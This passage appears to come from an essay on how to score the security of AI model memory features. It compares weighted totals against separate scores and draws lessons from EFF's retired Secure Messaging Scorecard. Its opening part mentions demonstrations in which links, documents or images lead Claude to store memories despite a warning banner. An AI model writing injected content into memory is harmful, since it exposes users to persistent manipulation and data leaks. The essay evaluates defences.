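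The two results also measure different things. "Warns User" describes a feature of the interface, while 24 of 25 is a count of stored memories. The page doesn't report what Claude saves if the user ignores the banner and sends the message, and Rehberger's image test of Claude showed that a warning doesn't rule out a memory write.

Giri's page is typical of personal demonstrations. It's vivid and readers can try the attack themselves, but it doesn't give the test date, number of attempts, plan or app version. It says ChatGPT runs pre-filled prompts automatically, yet its instructions tell the reader to press send. The page is useful as a list of claims to test, but it's weak evidence for any of them.

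A tester could measure the effect of the delivery route by giving Claude the same harmless request once through a link and once in a document, and sending the linked message even if the banner appears.

### One total or six scores

Even assessors who agree on every score can recommend different products. The table shows two invented products.

| Criterion | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | 4 | 2 |
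| Provenance | 1 | 2 |
| Scope | 3 | 2 |
| Visibility | 4 | 2 |
| Exfiltration hardening | 2 | 2 |
| Enterprise policy | 1 | 4 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **15** | **14** |
| **Total, enterprise policy counts double** | **16** | **18** |
| **Weakest score** | **1** | **2** |

A wins by one point on equal weights. B wins if enterprise policy counts double, and also if the weakest score decides. If *w* is the weight on enterprise policy and the other weights are 1, the totals are

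A: 14 + *w*

B: 10 + 4*w*,

so B leads once *w* is greater than 4/3. A company that considers enterprise policy one and a half times as important as each other criterion should choose B. For someone with a consumer account, that criterion doesn't apply, and A wins by 14 to 10.

Differences in weight accounted for only 6% of the disagreement between the ESG agencies, but when two products have close scores, either weight or measurement can determine which ranks higher. If the observations support a score of either 3 or 4 for A's gating, A's total would be 14–15, and the two products might tie.

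Adding scores also assumes that every one-point increase matters equally. The 0–4 scale puts controls in order, but nobody has shown that moving from 0 to 1 prevents as much harm as moving from 3 to 4. Ranking by the weakest score avoids this assumption but ignores the other scores, so a product with a single 1 and five 4s would rank below one that scored 2 throughout.

A total score is still useful. Many buyers won't study six scores for each of four vendors, and anyone who has to pick one product must weigh the criteria somehow. A published formula makes those weights visible. It also gives vendors a simple target, although they may pursue it by improving whichever criterion takes the least effort.

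Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) make a related argument that requiring all ESG ratings to follow one standard would lock in an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. They still find useful information in the existing ratings, especially about the relationship with stock returns.

Separate scores are the better choice for assistant memory because readers can calculate any total from the six scores but can't recover the scores from a total. A publisher who also wants a total could let readers set the weights and show them when their weights change the ranking.

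### The Secure Messaging Scorecard

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, tried to compare messaging apps in a similar way. Its *Secure Messaging Scorecard*, released in November 2014, was a table with check marks for seven yes-or-no questions. The questions included whether the app encrypted messages with a key the provider couldn't access, whether past messages would stay secure if someone stole the user's keys, and whether the app had undergone an independent security audit. EFF said the results were not endorsements.

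Security experts soon objected. The Daily Dot reported that Cryptocat had received a perfect score despite a history of broken security. EFF's Peter Eckersley replied that the audits had found many bugs, which had since been fixed, and that this is what audits are for. That's a fair point, but a check mark doesn't show whether an audit was thorough. EFF acknowledged that its three columns on code review were signs of good practice, not guarantees.

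In 2016, two researchers found vulnerabilities in RetroShare, an app with six of the seven check marks on EFF's Secure Messaging Scorecard. Help Net Security's *How the EFF was pushed to rethink its Secure Messaging Scorecard* also reports complaints that EFF hadn't explained which criteria mattered most.

One EFF staff member interviewed for *What is a Good Secure Messaging Tool?* (Musiani and Ermoshina, 2017) said the team had meant the table mainly as a checklist for developers, but "it backfired" when users treated it as advice on which app to choose. Staff worried that this could endanger people in countries such as Syria and Egypt. Another staff member said the team had tried to serve both groups, and the result was too hard for users to interpret correctly and too simple for engineers.

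EFF archived the scorecard in August 2016 and began work on a replacement that would sort apps into tiers, with a paragraph about each. It planned to leave the top tier empty, because staff knew of no app that was both easy to use and highly secure against a government attacker. Techdirt's *There's No Quick Fix For Securing Communications* (2018) reported that EFF later gave up on the replacement too. EFF explained that the scorecard format had "dangerously oversimplified" the question. After several drafts and tests, it had concluded that it couldn't describe many popular apps consistently and completely while allowing for its readers' different situations.

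EFF's reasons also apply to assistant memory. EFF warned that an app's advantages can change "suddenly or even imperceptibly", and an assistant's can too after an unannounced server-side change. People also face different threats. Someone worried about a spouse or employer with access to their phone may need disappearing messages more than strong encryption. A freelancer who uses an assistant for product advice has little use for the audit records that a bank would need. EFF would still give a short answer if pressed, "Probably Signal or WhatsApp", but it followed this with the drawbacks of each.

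One critic on the forum Hacker News argued that having no criteria would be better than a list that made dangerous endorsements. That seems too strong, because without criteria users would have to rely on vendors' own claims. Musiani and Ermoshina also found that the scorecard prompted developers to discuss what good security means and how to compare tools.

A 0–4 score with an evidence grade gives more information than a check mark, but users could still mistake a high score for an endorsement. Old scores are also a risk. EFF warns on its archived page that people should not use it to evaluate any of the listed tools, since many have changed, "some for the better, some for the worse". If scores for assistant memory expire after 90 days, the page that lists them will need a similar warning by then.
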